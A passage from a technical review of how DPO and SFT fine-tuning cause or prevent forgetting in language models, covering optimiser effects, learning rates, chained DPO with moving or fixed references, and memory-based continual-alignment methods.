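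Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when its gradient weight, βσ(−βu), falls below some tolerance τ. Solving for the margin gives

u = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the weight is below the tolerance from the beginning and the model never gets going. Above that, the final margin rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then falls. With τ = 0.0006, the formula makes the margin at β = 0.002 about 1.5 times the margin at β = 0.01, which happens to be the ratio of the two measured KLs. (He estimated τ from the same series of experiments, so this is a check on the shape of the curve and not an independent prediction.)

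Because β and the learning rate both affect the step size, runs can also have the same loss at very different distances from the reference. On the UltraFeedback preference dataset, Kruzhilov doubled β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KLs differed by a factor of about three, and the win rates in a test of chat quality differed by about 14 percentage points. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed in KL by a factor of about ten. So with trained language models, as in the two-response example, you can't tell from the DPO loss how far a model has moved.

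Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, however, and there the argument changes. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so multiplying every gradient by 0.05 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Kruzhilov writes the update as

−η m / (√v + ε/β)

where η is the learning rate, m and v are the two running averages computed without the factor β, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. β now matters only if it is so small that ε/β is comparable to √v. From the logs of two AdamW runs, he estimates that at the start of training Adam's updates are halved at a β of about 0.00001 for one model and 0.0000007 for the other. In the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, Adam cancels the factor almost completely.

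If Lin and Han used an optimiser of this kind, the low starting weight of Reward-SFT explains very little of its result. The later shrinkage of the weight would still make the updates smaller, because Adam adapts to it only slowly. With 4,000 examples, batches of 32 and two epochs, their runs had 250 updates. At its standard setting, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates, so the average would still include the large gradients from the start. If the gradients stayed constant for 125 updates and then fell to a tenth of their size, the final updates would be about a seventh as large as the first ones.

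Adam also preserves the relative weights of different examples and losses. A well-learned pair still contributes less to the gradient than a new one in the same batch. When a method adds DPO and SFT losses, as φ-DPO does, β still affects how much each contributes to the combined gradient.

### SFT with smaller steps

Under Adam, lowering β at a fixed learning rate is therefore a poor substitute for lowering the learning rate, but the learning rate itself matters a great deal. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated several experiments in which SFT had forgotten far more than on-policy methods. One was the tool-use task from the work on self-distillation with demonstrations, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update). The scores are percentages averaged over three random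 seeds, and the old-skills column averages six benchmarks, including IFEval.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Old skills | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 |
| SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 |
| Self-distillation | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 |

The SFT run with gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old skills. On IFEval, the benchmark central to Lin and Han's argument, it lost about three points, while the other SFT run lost 33. That difference between two SFT runs is larger than the gap on which Lin and Han base their whole case for the reward formula.

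The result was more striking when Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer general-knowledge questions from MMLU. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128, SFT gained 9.3 points on the new task and lost 33.0 on the old ones. With a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, it gained 12.1 points and lost none on the old ones. GRPO gained 12.0 and lost 1.2.

These runs suggest that the size of each update matters more than the total distance the settings allow the weights to move. Every run lasted two epochs, so reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 meant eight times as many updates. Each update used a fifth of the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over the run was 1.6 times as large as before, yet the forgetting disappeared. Joshi and colleagues also measured in three ways how far the weights had moved, and found no noticeable difference between settings that caused severe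 forgetting and settings that didn't.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer an explanation. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on dialogue data and compared runs at the same training loss. Higher learning rates led to worse scores on general tasks and larger changes in the models' internal representations. Within a single update, the representations changed roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the improvement in the loss showed diminishing returns. For example, if doubling the step's length doubles the change in the representations but improves the loss only 1.5 times as much, reaching a given loss with the longer steps changes the representations by a third more.

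Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training. Joshi and colleagues also saw severe forgetting begin early, and doubt that running fewer epochs would prevent it. This is a problem for the idea that DPO protects old skills by giving less weight to examples it has already learned. At the start, every DPO pair has its full starting weight, and under Adam the first steps are about as long as SFT's at the same learning rate. If most of the damage happens then, the weights fall too late to prevent it.

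*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) introduces FINCH, a method that does the opposite of DPO's weighting. FINCH makes small updates while the loss on a batch is high, when the risk of forgetting is expected to be greatest, and allows larger ones as the model fits the new data better. The paper also reports that a fixed low learning rate reduced forgetting but severely hurt performance on the new task, so smaller steps can harm new-task performance more than they did in the tool-use experiment.

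A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base learned to reason from worked solutions. One epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 14.7% to 44.3% and lowered its IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3%. After one epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁵, the scores were 28.7% and 40.5%, so the model learned less and forgot more. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the AIME score to 39.0%, but IFEval recovered only to 41.6%. These runs may be a poor guide to chat models, because a base model has had no training as an assistant.

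The training method can still matter after careful tuning. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam, the best overall SFT setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on old skills, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Among settings that lost no more than three points, SFT gained at most 7.3 points and self-distillation 18.5. Self-distillation also avoided severe forgetting over a wider range of learning rates.

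### The missing experiment

DPO might have the same kind of tolerance. In the matched comparison on legal and medical data, DPO forgot much less than SFT at the same learning rate. If the optimiser was Adam-type, neither the learning rate nor the factor β/2 explains that gap. But the two models were trained on different answers, and the shared learning rate may have suited SFT poorly. Joshi and colleagues did not test DPO, but they list it among the methods that researchers should examine in the same way.

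A decisive experiment would train one model with DPO on a set of preference pairs, and others with SFT and Reward-SFT on only the chosen answers from the same pairs. It would repeat each method with several random seeds and a range of learning rates and batch sizes, and would also vary β for DPO and Reward-SFT. Choosing the best run by its score on the new task alone would be a mistake. In the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, doing so raised SFT's score on the new task by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on the old ones by 7.1. They propose choosing the run with the highest sum of gain and retention, or the one with the largest gain among those that forget less than a fixed amount.

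The researchers would then compare runs with equal gains on the new task and measure the KL from the starting model on both new and old prompts. If well-tuned SFT forgot no more than DPO, the apparent protection would come from the training settings. If DPO forgot less and had a lower KL, its loss function would be keeping the model closer to its starting point. If DPO forgot less at the same KL, the benefit would come from which responses changed, and the argument that DPO protects old skills by limiting the distance from the starting model would be wrong.

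Another control would test whether it helps that the reward formula slows training on each example separately. SFT would weight all examples equally, using the average weight at each step of a Reward-SFT run, so that both runs slowed down at the same rate. If SFT then caused no more forgetting than Reward-SFT, a developer could get the same protection from a learning-rate schedule, without a reference model.

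Such a study need not take much compute. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that starts with the smallest batch size and narrows the range of learning rates after each run. It moves to lower rates if the run lost more than two points on old skills, and to higher ones otherwise. The search evaluated four SFT settings per task instead of 21, and found the best one on two of their three tasks. On the third, the bar exam, the setting it selected was 2.72 points worse than the best in combined gain and retention. They also arrived at the same settings when they tested only general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests instead of all nine old skills.

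## What builds up when DPO is repeated with each new model as the reference?

The rewards build up, and the limit on how far the model can move from its first version rises with them. At each step, Truong and colleagues use the model from the previous step as the reference. Even if each model stayed close to the one before it, the last could end up far from the first. This matters because a continual learner may go through many stages and is supposed to keep even the abilities it had at the start.

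### A chain of ideal stages

Call the first model π_0 and the models after successive stages π_1, π_2 and so on. As in the derivation of DPO, a stage that reaches its exact optimum multiplies its reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to add up to one. If every stage does this, with rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, the model after n stages is

π_n(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp([r_1(x, y) + … + r_n(x, y)]/β) / Z(x)

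The rewards add up while β stays the same. If the rewards within each stage differ by at most R, the KL divergence from the first model is at most R/β after one stage and nR/β after n stages. With the same reward each time, ten stages at β = 0.1 produce the same model as a single stage at β = 0.01.

Suppose π_0 gives two responses, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's in each of two stages. With β = 0.1, each stage adds 10 nats to A's log-probability margin over B. As before, the forward KL from π_0 at a margin of u is log cosh(u/2).

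| From | To | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| π_0 | π_1 | 4.31 |
| π_1 | π_2 | 0.0004 |
| π_0 | π_2 | 9.31 |

The second stage more than doubles the distance from the first model, π_0, but its forward KL from its own reference, π_1, is close to zero. π_1 gives B a probability of only 0.000045, so this KL gives very little weight to B becoming another 22,000 times rarer. If the second stage instead reversed the preference and restored π_0 exactly, the forward KL from π_1 would be 0.69 nats, about 1,700 times as much as for moving further away from π_0.

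Distillation has the same weakness when the teacher is the previous model, because a penalty based on π_1's probabilities can do little to preserve an answer that π_1 has almost stopped giving.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that ideal stages with a moving reference bring the model steadily closer to the policy with the highest reward. If every stage uses the same reward, the chain formula implies that all the probability eventually goes to the best response. The first model affects only how responses tied for best share that probability.

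### Why developers move the reference anyway

Updating the reference between rounds often gives better results on the task being trained. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that, over several rounds of DPO on mathematics, updating the reference each round beat keeping it fixed by a large margin. The diversity of the model's solutions also fell quickly. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) replaces the reference between stages of increasing difficulty so that the KL penalty is "effectively reset to zero".

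*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compromises by replacing the reference only when the estimated reverse KL from it passes a threshold. This reduces the number of resets, but each one allows the model to move again, so the threshold doesn't limit the total distance.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that small changes can accumulate in such a chain. They gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran repeated cycles of DPO, with chosen responses from the latest model and rejected ones from the first. When each cycle started from the latest model and used it as the reference, the trait grew stronger over a wide range of settings and in some runs became extreme. When each cycle started from the first model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. It grew in only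 one configuration, where it stopped growing after the second cycle.

This fits the chain formula, since a restart allows only one stage's worth of movement. But restarting changed both the reference and the initial weights, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered. The data was also designed to push the model away from its first version. Roe and colleagues doubt that DPO's KL penalty can prevent slow drift in a model's general behaviour, and suggest alternating DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated dataset.

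Errors in the preference data can accumulate too. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in 10% of pairs. The win rate against the original SFT model's answers rose from 56.8% in the first round to 61.5% in the second, then fell to 59.7% in the third. On prompts from a different dataset, it fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the third round, close to the 50% that would mean no improvement over the SFT model.

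Without swapped labels, the win rate rose in every round, so the moving reference alone didn't cause the decline. When Fu and Xue made the reference a weighted average of all the models so far, the third-round win rate reached 68.4% on one dataset and 58.7% on the other. These win rates measure the quality of answers, not whether the model kept its earlier abilities.

### Two preferences in turn

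In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiments on a chain of DPO stages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on another, using LoRA, β = 0.3 and one epoch per stage. The second stage started from the first stage's model and used it as the reference. They tested two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders.

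Bhandari and colleagues always used the original model as the reference for testing. The margins below are averages of βu on held-out pairs, so zero means no change from the original model. The last column is a prediction from the chain formula. If rewards add, the final margin on the first objective should equal the change from training on that objective alone plus the change from training on the other alone. Both numbers come from the first-stage results, because they ran both orders.

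| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | First-objective margin after stage 1 | After stage 2 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 0.563 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 3.685 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 0.920 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 15.389 |
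| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 1.383 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 14.347 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 12.802 |

The prediction has the right direction in all eight cases and is never off by more than about a quarter. This suggests that the forgetting occurs because harmlessness training lowers the margin on helpfulness pairs, whether or not the model has already learned to be helpful. It doesn't mean that the models reached the ideal optimum, because the margins would also add if each stage had the same effect regardless of what came before it.

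This is clearest in HH-RLHF. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 in the original model and by 0.503 in a model that had just learned helpfulness and was serving as the reference, so the reference did not noticeably protect the helpfulness preference. A reference trained on harmlessness may have protected that preference a little, since helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.218 in that model, compared with 0.362 in the original. Fewer than 1% of prompts appear in both sets, so these effects must come from how the network generalises between prompts.

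Bhandari and colleagues also report the share of pairs on which the model favours the chosen response more than the original model did. For helpfulness in HH-RLHF, this share fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, still above the neutral 50%, so the forgetting was only partial. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it fell from 67.3% to 57.4% even though the average margin on the same pairs doubled. This can happen when a minority of pairs gain a lot while most of the others get worse.

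In the UltraFeedback runs, the second stage strengthened the first preference because honest answers and answers that follow instructions have a lot in common. Training only on instruction following raised the honesty margin to 7.471, more than training only on honesty did.

These results also show that keeping a preference is different from staying close to an earlier model. The preference that survived best, harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, had a final margin at β = 0.3 that corresponds to a log-odds shift of about 56 nats, compared with 2.4 nats in HH-RLHF. Bhandari and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence, but a method that held the model near its original log-odds would have prevented this preference from forming.

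### Which pairs changed, and why

To find out where the changes were concentrated, Bhandari and colleagues sorted the pairs into quarters by how strongly the model preferred the chosen response after the first stage. They measured this preference by the difference in average log-probability per token, without a reference model. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the quarter with the strongest preferences lost 0.093 on average, while the quarter with the weakest lost nothing. When honesty followed instruction following in UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter gained 0.805 and the weakest gained 0.106.

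Both patterns would appear if the second stage roughly shrank or stretched all the preferences in proportion, so they may not need a special explanation. The pattern isn't universal, though. When helpfulness followed harmlessness in HH-RLHF, the weakest quarter lost more than the strongest (0.025 against 0.009). In UltraFeedback, about a fifth of the pairs declined while the average rose.

Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether the second objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the first. During the second stage, they measured the cosine between the two objectives' gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. It stayed between −0.007 and 0.028, which is close to perpendicular. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of forgetting, and suggest drift, differences in signal strength or the absence of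 the old data as other possible causes.

But in UltraFeedback, where each objective strongly helped the other, the cosine was just as close to zero, at 0.004 and −0.001. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't rule out harm. The gradients have about 84 million components and come from small batches, so noise may hide most of their overlap. A small overlap can also add up over hundreds of steps.

Their other test is even less informative. It compares the direction of the second-stage update with the LoRA weights at the end of the first stage, and again finds a cosine near zero. LoRA trains matrices in pairs, and one matrix of each pair normally starts with random values. With the default initialisation in the software they used, those values alone would have a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 48.9. The first-stage weights had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4, so they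 probably still consisted mostly of the initial random values. Almost any update would be nearly perpendicular to them, including one that completely undid the first stage.

The near-zero cosines therefore don't identify the cause. The additive pattern in the margins is better evidence, and it suggests that the cause is the content of the second dataset.

### When SFT and DPO alternate

Many training pipelines run SFT before DPO or further SFT after it. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a simplified language model and datasets they construct, DPO followed by SFT never reaches the best weighted compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts.

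A case with two responses, A and B, shows why. Suppose the preference data always favour A, while A and B appear equally often as answers in the SFT data. However far DPO raises the probability of A, enough SFT afterwards brings it back to 50%. Minimising the sum of the two losses, with β = 1 and a starting model that gives A and B equal probability, puts A at 75%. When the two stages are run in sequence, each goes to its own optimum because its loss doesn't include the other dataset.

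The theorem doesn't show whether DPO's reference model protects against forgetting, because SFT causes the forgetting and has no reference model. When DPO comes after SFT, Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting because the preference data come from a different distribution than the SFT data, which is the same coverage problem as before.

To fix this, they train on the DPO and SFT losses together. Adding the losses at every step works but needs more memory and time. Their first method, ALRIGHT, alternates randomly between DPO and SFT updates, with probabilities set by the desired balance. They prove that its gap from the best compromise shrinks towards zero as training continues. Their second method, MAXRIGHT, updates whichever weighted loss is currently further from its own best value.

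They tested these methods on Llama 3 8B with three different balances between SFT and DPO. Sequential training won between 57% and 66% of comparisons with the answers in a preference dataset, and ALRIGHT won between 86% and 88%. Their MMLU scores differed by at most about three points in either direction. So joint training mainly helped preserve the preferences, and the choice of method had little effect on general knowledge.

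*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning with 15 preference objectives. It adds one objective at a time and keeps all the earlier ones in the reward. With Qwen3-0.6B, the method averaged 44.8 on held-out benchmarks, 5.5 points more than the best alternative. It also sets the order and weights of the objectives, so keeping the old ones may account for only part of the gain.

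### Fixed and mixed references

Keeping π_0 as the reference throughout protects the original abilities by limiting the total distance from π_0. The ideal model after the second stage is then π_0 exp(r_2/β)/Z, whose distance from π_0 is again at most R/β. But r_1 does not appear in this formula, so the optimum contains nothing the first stage taught, even if training starts from π_1. Updating the reference at each stage retains what was learned after π_0 but removes the limit on total distance.

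In self-play, Alami and colleagues use a geometric mixture of the previous model and the original one as the reference. It is proportional to π_(t−1)^α π_0^(1−α), where α is the weight on the previous model. In the ideal case, each stage keeps a share α of the log-odds gained so far and adds its own reward, so the total can't exceed R/[β(1 − α)], however many stages follow.

| Reference | Share of a stage's reward left three stages later | Limit on the KL from π_0 |
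|---|---|---|
| Previous model (α = 1) | 100% | Rises by R/β per stage |
| Mixture, α = 0.95 | 86% | 20 R/β |
| Mixture, α = 0.8 | 51% | 5 R/β |
| First model (α = 0) | 0% | R/β |

Alami and colleagues found that with α below 0.8 the models stayed too close to the base model to improve much, so they report results only for α = 0.95. That value makes little difference over their three iterations. A margin of 10 nats per stage would add up to 28.5 nats instead of 30. The limit matters only over much longer chains.

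### Adding a memory

If old prompts are missing from the data, the model will not see them, whichever reference is used. Methods with a memory try to supply them. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in turn, from general instructions and helpfulness to safety and truthfulness. Their preference loss is the focal loss from φ-DPO with γ = 2. They also store a sample of old pairs and mix it into each new task. After each task, they discard the weakest components of the weight update and halve the part that lies in directions earlier updates used.

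When another language model scored the answers, LifeAlign had a backward transfer (BWT) of 1.3 points, compared with −9.2 for plain sequential training and −6.7 for replaying old data. Its final score of 57.4 was about the same as that of a model trained on all six datasets together (57.0). The sequential result doesn't isolate DPO's effect, because training also included SFT at 20 times DPO's learning rate.

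In Li and colleagues' ablation, BWT was −7.0 without the focal loss and weight editing. The focal loss alone improved it to −4.5, and weight editing alone improved it to almost zero. The focal loss, which has the same form as φ-DPO's loss, therefore prevented only about a third of the forgetting in this longer chain of preferences. Weight editing prevented nearly all of it, even though it can't distinguish a harmful step in an old direction from a useful one.

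An earlier method, *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a penalty on changes in log-probability from the previous model. The penalty is strong for likely responses with a high reward and weak for likely responses with a low reward, which the model should be free to drop.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to summarise online posts about relationships, and then posts on other subjects. After the second task, the reward score on the first had fallen by 0.080 with plain PPO and by 0.030 with Li and Hoiem's distillation added. With CPPO it rose by 0.161. It fell by 0.051 when CPPO gave every response the same retention weight, so varying the weight between responses mattered. But CPPO did much worse on the six LifeAlign datasets, where Li and colleagues' version had a BWT of −10.2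 on the judged answers, slightly below plain sequential training. Summarising posts on two sets of subjects is a much easier test than moving between helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy.
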